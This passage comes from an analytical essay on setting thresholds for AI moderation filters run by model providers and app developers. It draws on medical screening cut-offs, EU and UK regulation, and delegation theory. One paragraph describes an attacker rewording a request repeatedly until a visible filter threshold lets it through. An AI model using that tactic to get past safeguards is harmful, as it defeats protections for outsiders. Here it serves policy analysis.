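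Because the cut-off changed in the middle of a round, researchers could compare people first tested with a cut-off of 15 with those first tested with a cut-off of 47. Everyone's second test, two years later, used 47. Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020), in *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, counted the people with cancer or an advanced adenoma per 1,000 participants.

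| | First tested at 15 | First tested at 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the first round | 43.3 | 31.5 |
| Found in the second round | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Total | 52.6 | 45.6 |

The higher cut-off missed 11.8 people per 1,000 in the first round, but the second round reduced the gap to 7.0, recovering about 40 percent of the loss. For cancer alone, the totals were 7.5 and 6.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The programme did not assign people to the two groups at random, but the gap for cancers and advanced adenomas combined remained after adjustment for age.

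People aged 75 and 76 in 2014 were too old to be invited to the second round, so whatever the higher cut-off had missed in them would stay undetected until they had symptoms. Kooyker and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cancers found in the second round were still at an early stage.

Among people who had scored below the cut-off in the first round, between 15 and 47, 12 percent had cancer or an advanced adenoma in the second, compared with 0.6 percent of those with no detectable blood. Kooyker and colleagues suggest retesting people just below the cut-off sooner, which is possible only if the programme keeps their scores and not just a yes-or-no result.

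The Dutch programme can also count many of the cancers it misses. Breekveldt, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, linked screening results to the national cancer registry. Of 2.15 million people with a negative first test at the 47 cut-off, 2,256 were diagnosed with bowel cancer before their next test was due. Screening had found 12,183 cancers, so the test appeared to catch 84 percent. A second method, which compares the missed cancers with the number expected without screening, gave 76 percent. Of the colon cancers the test missed, 28 percent had reached the most advanced stage, compared with 7 percent of those found by screening.

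Researchers have used the same records to check whether the cut-off works equally well for rich and poor. Van der Meulen, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic differences in participation and diagnostic yield within the Dutch national colorectal*, found cancer or an advanced adenoma in 56 to 58 percent of the people examined, in rich and poor areas alike. People in the poorest areas were less likely to return the kit or attend a colonoscopy, and changing the cut-off wouldn't fix that.

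### One HIV test for two purposes

The stool test has one cut-off for screening and another for patients with symptoms. In *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992), the psychologist John Swets argued that HIV antibody tests call for different thresholds when laboratories screen donated blood and when they diagnose people, because the base rates and the harm from each error differ. These tests produce a continuous reading, and the manufacturer's instructions specify the level that counts as positive.

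A blood bank that rejects a healthy donation loses one unit of blood, while releasing an infected one could kill the recipient. If releasing an infected unit is 10,000 times as bad, the bank should discard any unit whose chance of infection is about 1 in 10,000 or higher. Wrongly telling someone that they have HIV is far more harmful than discarding their blood. A doctor who considered a missed diagnosis ten times as bad as a false one should diagnose HIV only if its probability is at least about 9 percent. These ratios are illustrative, but no single cut-off could suit both uses.

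Laboratories reduced the problem by adding a more specific test before making a diagnosis. A blood bank could discard a unit after a positive first test, while a doctor waited for both tests to agree. The diagnosis therefore followed what is called the confirm rule in stacked filters.

A provider can also use the same moderation score to block a request and to decide whether to suspend the user. After a false alarm, the nursing student may lose one answer if the request is blocked, but access to the whole app if the account is suspended. Suspension should therefore require stronger evidence than a block, such as a score above a higher threshold or a human review.

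### Newborn screening in the United States

US states choose their own cut-offs for newborn screening. Shortly after birth, a nurse takes a few drops of blood from the baby's heel, and a laboratory measures substances that can reveal rare inherited disorders. The federal government recommends which disorders to look for, but state programmes decide which readings require follow-up. The same reading could therefore lead to a second test in one state but not in another.

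There are good reasons for some of these differences. Laboratories use different methods, and hospitals may take the sample at different ages, which affects the readings even in healthy babies. Some states routinely test every baby twice, so they have a second chance to catch a disorder the first test missed. A national cut-off would not account for these differences.

A state has trouble choosing a good cut-off on its own because it sees so few cases of rare disorders. If a disorder affects one baby in 100,000 and the state has 50,000 births a year, its laboratory will see about one case every two years. Small AI developers have the same problem because they see few harmful requests.

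The laboratories addressed this by pooling their data. McHugh and colleagues (2011), in *Clinical validation of cutoff target ranges in newborn screening of metabolic disorders by tandem mass spectrometry*, combined results from 130 sites in 45 countries, including more than 10,000 confirmed cases. For each substance, they compared the readings of healthy and affected babies and defined a target range for the cut-off between the two groups. Only 42 percent of the 5,341 cut-offs laboratories had submitted fell within these ranges.

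Local conditions may justify some of the cut-offs outside the range, but more than half were outside it, and it is unlikely that all of those had good local reasons. The shared data let each laboratory check its choice while still making the decision itself. Developers could benefit from a similar collection of confirmed harmful requests, scored by the filters they use.

### AI readers of mammograms

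An AI system that reads mammograms gives each one a score, and a threshold determines which women to recall for more tests. The vendor supplies a threshold, but a screening service's X-ray machines and patients may differ from those the vendor used to choose it.

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues tested a commercial AI system on three years of past mammograms from a regional UK service. With the threshold chosen in advance, the AI would have recalled 48.3 percent of women, compared with the 5.0 percent recalled by the service's human readers. Recalibrating the threshold on the service's own data reduced the AI's recall rate to 13.0 percent.

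The recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines changed the images the AI received, although the AI itself was the same. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the service had found, and 47 of the 138 whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings.

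The study used past images, so the AI didn't cause any unnecessary recalls. The study covered one product and one region, so other systems may transfer better. But it shows that a vendor's threshold can be badly wrong at a new site, and that the site can discover this by testing the system on its own past cases before using it.

Developers already have to watch for changes when a provider updates a classifier. The mammography study shows that scores can change even when the classifier stays the same. If the provider of the nursing app's model releases a version that writes longer answers or describes symptoms more bluntly, the developer's output filter may score harmless answers higher.

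### Where the comparison with moderation breaks down

Publishing the NHS's cut-off for bowel screening doesn't make tumours bleed less, but an attacker who can see a moderation filter's scores and threshold can keep rewording a request until it passes. If the filter misses 10 percent of harmful requests and each rewording is an independent attempt, the attacker has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one request through in ten tries. In bowel screening, repetition helps the programme catch more growths. Two rounds that each missed 20 percent of growths would together miss only 4 percent if their errors were independent.

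Real attempts are not independent, and a provider may notice someone rewording the same request. Many harmful requests also come from people who are not trying to evade anything. Publishing the threshold of a self-harm filter would do little damage in the case of the student in distress, so medicine's practice of openness suits that filter better than one against biological weapons.

The Dutch programme could accept a higher cut-off partly because 93.5 percent of earlier participants came back for the second round. Moderation filters sometimes get a second chance to catch a case too, as when a distressed user sends several messages. But someone who has received working instructions for a weapon doesn't need to ask again. The Dutch results therefore don't support a looser threshold where one answer can do most of the harm.

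Missed harm is also much harder to confirm in AI moderation than in medical screening. A missed cancer usually leads to symptoms, a diagnosis and an entry in a registry, which researchers can link to the original test. If a chatbot's answer helps someone hurt another person, the provider and developer may never find out. They have to estimate misses by testing the filter on labelled examples or reading traffic that it let through.

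The Dutch results suggest that reviewers should start with the requests that score just below the threshold. In the running example, a filter with a threshold of 1.73 lets through about 9,500 of 10,000 requests, and roughly one in 930 of those is harmful. Among the 680 or so that score within half a unit below the threshold, about one in 107 is harmful, so a reviewer who read them all would find about 6 of the 10 harmful requests the filter missed.

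Checking only the requests that score just below the cut-off would miss harmful content that the filter scores very low. In the Dutch registry study, about half of the people with missed cancers had no measurable blood in their first test, so checking only results just below the cut-off would not have found them. A provider therefore also needs to read a random sample of low-scoring requests, even though most will be harmless.

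In bowel screening, the person who might have an unnecessary colonoscopy is the same person whose cancer the test might miss. That makes it reasonable to combine both harms in one measure of health, although a shortage of colonoscopies affects other patients too. In moderation, misses and false alarms often harm different people, so a threshold that minimises total harm can still be unfair to users or to outsiders.

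A positive stool test also leads to a more accurate examination, so the medical results support strict thresholds mainly for filters that pass flagged requests to a better classifier or a human reviewer.

Public oversight can be slow. The UK National Screening Committee's *Bowel cancer* page lists the last review as August 2018 and the estimated completion of the next as 2023 to 2024. The committee recommended a cut-off of 20, and England will have taken almost ten years from that recommendation to reach 80. AI models and their filters change in months, so the Dutch system of continuous monitoring would be a better example for moderation than a committee that reviews the evidence every few years.

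No public body has a role like the UK committee's for stacked moderation filters. The committee could consider missed cancers, unnecessary colonoscopies and hospital capacity together because Sheffield had estimated all of them for the whole programme. The provider and developer each know something about their own filter, but nobody routinely measures the combined errors of the two. The US government's intervention over Fable 5 led to a filter with more false alarms on coding requests. A body with the UK committee's task would have had to estimate that increase before recommending the change.

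## Who answers for the errors in law and contract

No public body sets thresholds for layered moderation filters, so a company's legal reasons to be strict or lenient come from its contracts and from broader laws on online content and AI. These rules differ in whether they penalise missing harmful content or blocking acceptable content, and the main EU and UK laws set no numerical limit on either error.

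### Responsibility without control

Under Microsoft's terms, the developer is responsible for what the whole application does. According to *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, a Microsoft guide from around 2024, customers are "responsible for ensuring that applications integrating Azure OpenAI comply" with its code of conduct. The guide gives no error rates for its strictness levels. At the time, Microsoft was not accepting new customers into the group that could apply to switch the filters off.

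If Microsoft's filter blocks too much even at the loosest level, most developers can only complain or move to another provider, because their own filters can't restore a blocked request.

Terms like OpenAI's, which let a provider suspend an organisation for repeated high-risk traffic, can undo the benefit of coordinating two filters. When the provider's threshold is 1.73, the nursing app's developer gets the best results with a threshold of 2.48. But 30 of every 100 harmful requests then reach the provider, compared with 10 if the developer also uses 1.73.

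OpenAI's strictest checks concern biology and cybersecurity. If a provider counted self-harm flags the same way, including requests its own filter blocked, the developer would have a reason to return its threshold to 1.73, which would protect its account more than its users. In every 10,000 requests, the two filters would then miss two fewer harmful ones and block 336 more harmless ones.

Anthropic's charges for some biology refusals likewise make the developer pay for false alarms that only Anthropic could have prevented.

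### Reporting accuracy under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains the most direct legal duty to disclose error rates. It applies to intermediary services, which carry or store content that their users supply. Article 15 requires them to report on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Small companies are generally exempt. A forum for nursing students would be an intermediary service, but the nursing app fits the description less well because a model writes its answers.

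The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that its literal meaning, the share of correct decisions, is unsuitable when harmful content is rare. The Act also leaves open which data a service should test its tools on and who decides the right answers. Wei and colleagues warn that this allows deficient reporting.

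Under the literal meaning of accuracy, a looser filter can even score higher. In the running example, the filter classifies 95.7 percent of requests correctly at a threshold of 1.73 and 99.1 percent at 2.50. A company could therefore report better accuracy by raising its threshold from 1.73 to 2.50, even though this would let three times as many harmful requests through. Reporting precision and recall would reveal the change, because precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) would rise from 18 to 53 percent while recall (the share of harmful requests that are flagged) would fall from 90 to 69 percent.

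Article 15 also requires services to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. A reversal is normally a false alarm that a user noticed and contested, so the number of reversals is a rough minimum for wrongful blocking. The true number could be far higher, since many users won't complain.

The Act puts less pressure on services to find harmful content themselves. A company that hosts users' content isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. Governments may not require it to monitor everything. The largest platforms have further duties to reduce risks. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?*, concludes that EU rules effectively require advanced moderation that combines automation with human oversight.

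### Ofcom's balance between precision and recall

The UK's Online Safety Act goes further than the EU's law in requiring services to look for illegal content. Ofcom, the regulator, publishes codes of measures that services can follow to comply. Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom has recommended in these codes that certain services look for intimate images shared without consent. The recommendation covers high-risk pornography and file-sharing services, other high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, and large services at medium risk.

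The measure relies on hash matching, which compares each image's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints from known abusive images. One version, perceptual hashing, also finds altered copies, so someone has to set a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent images.

In Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the text of the measure, the matching must strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". The service has to take three things into account:

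- the risk of this kind of abuse on the service, including any available information about how common it is
- the share of flagged content that is a false positive
- how well the service identifies false positives afterwards

This is close to the cost-weighted rule, because the prevalence of the abuse gives the base rate and good checking afterwards makes each false alarm less harmful. But the list leaves out an estimate of how many abusive images the system misses, which a service needs to judge recall. It also doesn't specify how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

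The service must review the balance at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose the setting. Some database entries are unverified, meaning nobody had confirmed that the original image was abusive when its fingerprint was added. The first time an image matches one of these entries, the service must review the image before treating it as illegal. If the service changes the matching threshold, it must also review the first match at the new setting, a situation few rules for moderation filters address so directly.

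For other matches, the service may remove the image automatically if it has enough confidence in the technology. Moderators must still check an appropriate proportion. Under Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review*, that proportion depends partly on whether the system is "configured to prioritise recall". A service must therefore consider the threshold and the number of reviewers together.

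A service that doesn't use hash matching must show that its other methods work equally well. If it breaches its duties, Ofcom can fine it up to 10 percent of its global annual revenue (Ofcom, 2026). According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services by late October and opened investigations into the companies behind two adult sites. Several services had blocked UK visitors, which prevents every miss in the UK but also turns away every lawful user there.

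### Should the law give a number?

In 2025, Ofcom consulted on using the same wording for a wider set of automated tools. Graham Smith, a technology lawyer, objected in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) that the draft left each service to decide how accurate its tools should be and how many false positives to accept. Two similar services could reach completely different answers, and Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between them. Smith argued that users couldn't predict whether a service would remove their posts, so the rules might fail the human-rights requirement that restrictions on speech have a clear legal basis.

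The objection is serious, but a single national limit on false alarms would work poorly. In the running example, a common threshold for three applications caused 39 percent more harm than separate ones, even when the provider chose the best common value. It would be better for services to publish the written records Ofcom already recommends they keep for hash matching. Users could then see how many false positives a service accepts and why, and regulators could compare similar services.

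Smith also noticed that the draft required human review of only some flagged content, so a second automated tool could apparently judge the rest. One company would then run both layers of filtering. The draft had no minimum accuracy for the second tool, only a general expectation that services set their own accuracy targets for moderation.

Ofcom announced its final decisions on most of these proposals on 16 November 2026 (*Online Safety*, 2026). Certain services should use technology that can detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. A database of known images can't do this alone, so the task is closer to that of a moderation filter. The measures are not yet in force. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so the earliest possible date is in January 2027 (Murray, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*,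 2026). Ofcom plans to consult on tools for a broader range of harms in spring 2027.

Ofcom can also require a particular service to use an accredited tool against terrorism or child sexual abuse content. The tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government published in final form in September 2026. The May draft, Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), sets no maximum error rate. Under that draft, assessors grade the evidence that a tool's maker submits, and the tool needs at least 80 points out of 100 for its performance tests, which must include the false-positive rate.

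Under the May draft, a tool with many false alarms could in principle pass if its maker had tested it thoroughly and shown that it suited its intended setting. Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The audit therefore depends heavily on the maker's own tests. Ofcom can't use the power until there is a process for accrediting tools.

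### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act divides responsibility between "providers" and "deployers", but uses the words differently from the AI industry. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The company behind the nursing app would be the provider of an AI system, even though it builds on another company's model, and the nursing college would be the deployer.

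The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit assessment or some purposes in education. Providers must state how accurate these systems are, and deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the systems in use. A moderation filter isn't high-risk merely because it blocks content. The nursing app might be high-risk if it graded students or helped decide whom to admit to the course. Its filter would then be part of a high-risk system, and a filter that often blocked exam answers by mistake could affect the accuracy the developer must declare.

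The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They delay the rules for the Act's main list of high-risk uses until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Other high-risk rules will not apply until 2028.

The Omnibus also added a ban, which began to apply on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. For an image-generating application, the ban makes the consequences of a miss more serious without changing those of a false alarm.

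Separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind that developers build on, have applied since August 2025. Model companies must give developers information about a model's capabilities and limitations, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to include the error rates of the model's moderation filters. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

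A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. It lists filtering requests and answers as a possible safeguard and calls for safeguards to withstand attempts to get around them, but it sets no maximum miss rate. Companies that sign the code describe their safeguards mainly to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The AI Office may therefore learn more about a provider's filter than developers do, even when the filter blocks their users.

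### How liability moves a threshold

Suppose a new law doubles the nursing app developer's cost for each miss, for example by requiring compensation to victims. The cost ratio rises from 50 to 100, and the best threshold for a single filter falls from 1.73 to 1.50. Misses drop from about 10 to 7 per 10,000 requests, while false alarms rise from 416 to about 670. If the law also doubled the developer's cost for each false alarm, the ratio would return to 50 and the threshold to 1.73.

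A law that makes developers liable only for misses can still improve a threshold. If the fiction tool's developer has ignored harm to outsiders, making it pay for that harm would correct its threshold. The same law would make a developer too strict if the developer had already counted the harm to outsiders or had ignored much of the harm to its users.

The Online Safety Act's effect is harder to calculate because companies are fined for inadequate systems, and one missed image doesn't necessarily break the law. A company can reduce its legal risk by following Ofcom's measures and keeping good records, without changing its threshold. Ofcom's codes also protect users by providing for complaints and appeals. But the recent enforcement over intimate images concerns services that let too much through, and a company unsure what "appropriate" means has reason to err on the strict side.

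Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that the Act's supporters find Ofcom too cautious, while its critics complain of "baked-in over-removal". Both could be right, since a poor filter can miss a lot of harmful content and also block too much. Published error rates would show whether a service needs a different threshold or a better filter.

The Digital Services Act gives more weight to wrongful removal by letting users demand reasons and contest decisions. The AI Act's duties for powerful models mainly concern misses. Governments can also press for a stricter filter without a liability rule, as the US did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5.

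### Filters run by different companies

None of these laws requires anyone to measure the combined errors of filters run by separate companies. Under the Digital Services Act, a forum that moderates posts with another company's filter has to report on the accuracy of a tool whose scores it may never see. It must also give users a reason when it removes their posts, but a bare label such as "bio" from the filter's owner doesn't explain much. Ofcom's hash-matching measure makes the service responsible for reviewing its own setting, but doesn't address a filter that another company runs before or after the service's own.

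The AI Act comes closest to dealing with the problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A developer could use such an agreement to obtain a filter's error rates and advance notice of updates. But the requirement applies only to high-risk systems, whose rules have been delayed, and it doesn't mention joint errors.

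If a regulator asked both companies behind the nursing app for their records, each could show that its filter, with a threshold of 2.23, misses 22 percent of harmful requests and blocks 1.3 percent of harmless ones. Without knowing how correlated the two filters' errors are, the regulator couldn't tell whether 4.8 or 13.4 percent of harmful requests get past both. Both companies' records could be accurate, and neither company would have broken a rule by not knowing the correlation.

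## Ways to divide the choice between provider and developer

The law gives providers and developers wide freedom to decide who sets each threshold. In practice, the provider decides how much of the choice to give the developer, because it controls the API. Four tests help compare the options.

### Four tests for who should choose

The choice could go to whichever company knows the filter's error rates, the base rate and the harm from each error. Neither knows all three, since the provider is better placed to measure misses and the developer to measure false alarms.

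Another test is who is harmed by a badly chosen threshold, since a company that suffers from its own mistakes has a reason to avoid them. Neither company does well on this test, because end users and outsiders bear most of the harm. A developer loses customers over false alarms, so it will probably set the cost ratio too low. A provider could set it too high, because a disaster involving its model would damage its whole business, while a false alarm in someone else's application does it little harm.

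The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a third test, which places liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes the aim as minimising the total cost of accidents, including the costs of preventing them, spreading the losses and running the legal system.

People who apply this test to AI disagree about the answer. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a company that supplies a model can be liable for harm from products that others build on it. Sharkey's precedent is a US Supreme Court case about turbines to which another manufacturer added asbestos parts. The court held the turbine maker responsible for warning of the danger because it was often better placed to warn than the parts maker. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,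 reaches the opposite conclusion for securities law. It argues that a broker who uses a general AI model can prevent violations more easily than the model's provider, partly because the broker has compliance staff.

With two filters, the cheapest cost avoider can change as the thresholds move. Suppose the nursing app's provider has set its threshold at 1.73 and the developer has set its own at 2.48. If the developer tightens its filter slightly, each extra harmful request caught brings about 50 more false alarms. If the provider tightens its filter slightly, each extra catch brings about 165, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider at these settings. When both thresholds are at 2.23, each extra catch brings about 50 false alarms whichever company tightens, so neither has the advantage. The test shows which company should tighten next, which is more useful here than making one company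 responsible for everything.

The last test is who can observe the filters' joint errors. Neither the provider nor the developer can do this alone, but the provider is better placed to organise the measurement because, unlike the developer, it doesn't risk an account suspension.

### Choosing within limits

The tests point to different parties. Economists study this kind of situation in delegation theory, which began with work by Bengt Holmström in 1977. In the theory, a principal must make a decision but knows less than an agent with somewhat different aims. The principal names a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks one. In moderation, the provider is the principal, the developer is the agent and the decision is the threshold.

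In the standard example, the best decision for the principal lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent knows the value, and the agent always wants to go higher by a fixed amount *b*. The loss is the square of the distance from the best decision. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) restates the classical result. If *b* is below 1/2, the principal should let the agent choose anything up to a cap of 1 − *b*. The average loss is then

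*b*² − (4/3)*b*³,

compared with *b*² if the agent chooses freely and 1/12 if the principal always picks 1/2. If *b* is 1/2 or more, the principal should ignore the agent and pick 1/2.

The cap helps because an agent with free choice would sometimes choose a decision above 1, which is never right for the principal. Lowering the cap slightly below 1 corrects many decisions that are too high but makes a few too low.

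A fixed bias is a good description of a developer who ignores part of the harm. In the running example, a developer who counts only a tenth of the harm from misses sets the threshold too high by ln(10)/3, or about 0.77, whatever the true cost ratio is. A higher threshold is looser, so a provider floor on strictness is a cap on the threshold.

Suppose the true cost ratios run from 5 to 500, so that the best thresholds run from 2.50 down to 0.96, and every threshold in that range is equally likely. If developers count a third of the harm, *b* is 0.24 of the range and the cap is at 2.13. With this cap, the average loss is 47 percent of the loss from one common threshold, compared with 68 percent if developers choose freely. If developers count a tenth of the harm, *b* is exactly half the range, and under the model they get no discretion.

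The argument for an unbroken range of choices depends on several conditions. The principal must be able to commit to the range and can't pay or charge the agent according to the choice. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that an unbroken range is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates a condition from their work in terms of

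*T*(*x*) = *G*(*x*) × (the agent's preferred decision at *x* − the principal's average preferred decision in cases up to *x*),

where *G*(*x*) is the share of cases up to *x*. If the slope of *T* keeps rising, the principal has no reason to leave gaps in the range. In the standard example, *T* is *x*²/2 + *bx*, so its slope does keep rising.

Gaps in the permitted range can help when cases fall into separate groups. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the principal's best decision is 0.4 in half the cases and 0.9 in the rest, and the agent always wants to go 0.1 higher. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks the right one every time, because an agent who wants 0.5 prefers 0.4 to 0.9. A cap that allowed 0.9 would also allow 0.5, and the principal would do slightly worse.

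The principal also needs some idea of how common each kind of case is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who lacks this information and wants to limit the worst possible loss. In that setting, when *b* is at most 1/2, no fixed set of permitted decisions gives a better guarantee than free choice.

Critics of AI companies probably worry most about the models' assumption that the principal's aims are the right ones. A provider's aims can differ from society's. If a provider exaggerates the harm of misses, the floor that is best by its own standard will be too strict for everyone else.

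### Five arrangements on the same three applications

The table applies five arrangements to the fiction tool, the nursing app and the teenagers' chatbot, with one filter each. It shows the total harm from errors when each application receives 10,000 requests, rounded to the nearest ten. Each column assumes that developers take into account a different share of the harm from a miss. All the figures are illustrative.

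| Arrangement | Developers count all the harm | They count 40% | They count 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider sets 1.29 for everyone | 5,350 | 5,350 | 5,350 |
| Developers choose freely | 3,840 | 4,370 | 7,400 |
| Provider floor at 1.73 | 4,090 | 4,480 | 6,890 |
| Menu of 2.50, 1.73 and 0.96 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 7,310 |
| Floor at 1.73, lifted for the fiction tool after vetting | 3,840 | 4,250 | 6,730 |

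Letting developers choose their own thresholds costs less than the common threshold until they understate the harm by a factor of somewhere between four and five. The provider's result is also optimistic, because it assumes the provider knows all three cost ratios accurately when choosing the common threshold of 1.29.

The floor at 1.73 looks weak in the last column because it doesn't help the teenagers' chatbot, which accounts for most of the cost and needs a threshold of 0.96. A floor at 1.29 would reduce the total to 5,350, but only by turning the floor into a common threshold. A provider that knows which applications serve children could instead set a stricter floor for those applications.

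### When one company decides everything

The case for letting the provider decide is strongest for catastrophic misuse. Anthropic argued, in explaining its biology filter, that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities not available elsewhere. It also cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The developer of a study app can't assess threats like these or see an attacker trying several applications in turn.

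Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content* makes the general case against moderation by companies further from the user, such as internet providers, payment processors and domain registrars. The coalition, which includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that these companies have only blunt tools, since a web host can remove a whole site but not one post. They often have no relationship with the people they affect, so they can't notify them or hear an appeal. Users are also bound by the terms of every company in the chain, including companies they have never heard of.

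An AI provider's filter can block a single answer, so the point about blunt tools doesn't apply to it. The coalition also allows for rare exceptions, and biological weapons would be an obvious candidate. But the coalition's objection about notice and appeal does apply, because a nursing student who gets no answer may not know which company's model the app uses or how to complain to it. The objection is strongest for ordinary content such as fiction or medical revision, where the provider has no special knowledge of the danger.

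At the other extreme, the developer decides everything. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a filter built for this arrangement. With each request, the developer can specify which categories to check and how sensitive the filter should be. A provider couldn't anticipate every developer's needs. For example, a bank might look for leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site might turn off the filter for political content.

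The main objection to letting the developer choose is that it can keep customers by ignoring harm to outsiders. Liability could correct this if victims could trace the harm to a particular answer and the developer could afford to compensate them. Neither is likely for a small application whose output helps someone commit a serious crime. By contrast, Ansari reports that Williams and colleagues propose voluntary guidance and duties on model companies before any direct regulation of the developers who build on their models.

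Letting the developer choose freely therefore makes sense for errors whose effects mostly stay within the application. If the fiction tool lets through a murder scene that its readers find too gruesome, they can complain or leave, so the developer has good reason to respond.

### When a floor pays

A floor lets the provider protect outsiders and still leaves developers free to be stricter. Google's permanently active filters work this way for a few kinds of content. But a floor also restricts developers who have good reasons for a loose threshold.

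Suppose a developer uses a cost ratio of 5 when society's ratio is 50. The developer sets the threshold at 2.50, and the filter's errors cost about 1,597 units at society's ratio. A floor at 1.73 reduces that cost to 924.

Now suppose another developer's true ratio is 5. Under the same floor, its filter misses about 20 fewer harmful requests but blocks about 354 more harmless ones. The total loss rises by 251, from 216 to 467. Both developers would ask for 2.50, so the provider can't tell from that number which one is ignoring harm to outsiders.

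If *q* is the share of these developers who ignore it, the floor reduces the total cost when

673*q* > 251(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 27 percent. The required share depends heavily on how harmful a miss really is.

| Society's cost ratio, when the developer acts on 5 | Saved by a floor at 1.73 | Share of developers who must be ignoring the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57 | 82% |
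| 50 | 673 | 27% |
| 100 | 1,698 | 13% |
| 500 | 9,907 | 2.5% |

If society's ratio were below about 17, this floor would do more harm than good even if every developer ignored outsiders. At a ratio of 500, it would be worthwhile even if only one developer in 40 ignored them. Floors therefore make most sense for severe harms, and a provider should set them separately for each category.

A floor can also be milder than 1.73. When society's ratio is 50 and 27 percent of developers ignore the harm, a floor at 2.08 gives an average loss of about 494 units per 10,000 requests, compared with about 591 for either a floor at 1.73 or no floor. In this example, some floor is worth having whenever any developers ignore the harm, though it should be very mild if few do.

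A floor on the provider's own filter has another drawback when developers run a good second filter. With the provider's threshold at 1.73, the nursing app has a higher cost than it would if both companies chose 2.23. The provider could instead set the floor for the whole stack, for example by requiring that no more than 5 percent of harmful requests get past both filters. The two companies would then have to test the filters together, which few developers could manage without the provider's help.

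### A menu with published error rates

A menu gives developers several settings to choose from. Its advantage is that a moderate bias often doesn't change which one they choose. The nursing app's developer should choose 1.73, and will choose it over 2.50 as long as it acts on a cost ratio above about 17. The developer could therefore ignore nearly two thirds of the harm and still pick the right setting. If it could choose any threshold, the same bias would move the threshold to about 2.1. The effect is the same in Jia's example, where the agent stayed honest because of the gap between two permitted decisions.

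A menu offers little protection against a large bias. Developers who count only a tenth of the harm do almost as badly with the menu as with free choice, because they pick a setting one step too loose. A provider could address this by adding a floor to the menu, removing the loosest setting for categories where misses seriously harm outsiders.

Most providers already offer settings of this kind but leave out the error rates, so developers have to guess which setting suits them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a participant suspected that the company adjusts its undisclosed cut-offs by hand for each category, which developers can't check.

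Microsoft objects that no single accuracy figure fits every customer, so a provider could publish results for several kinds of traffic. A figure measured on medical questions would help the nursing app even if it didn't match the app's own rate exactly.

### Looser settings for vetted developers

Vetting lets a provider relax a filter for people with a good reason. Anthropic has three tiers for cybersecurity: one for teams that respond to attacks and analyse malware, one for authorised penetration testers, and one for tests of critical infrastructure and research on the most severe techniques. Users can't apply through the ordinary form to unblock tasks that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware.

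*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a security practitioner's essay, compares this vetting to the identity checks that banks must make before opening an account. The strongest argument for vetting is that a penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, so the only way to tell them apart is to know who is asking.

The comparison with banks works less well for developers, whose customers send most of the requests. A provider that vets the company behind a security product hasn't vetted the people who use it. Similarly, Ansari writes that identity checks on computing power are simpler for a large customer that trains one model than for a stream of small, automated requests.

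OpenAI deals with the problem by excluding products built for outside customers. It says vetted defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers, but it forbids them from reselling this access or building it into such products. A bank's security team could use the programme for its own work, but a developer who sells a security tool to banks could not use it to run the tool. To extend vetting to such developers, a provider would have to rely on them to check their own users. The nursing college could do this easily, since it knows who its students are.

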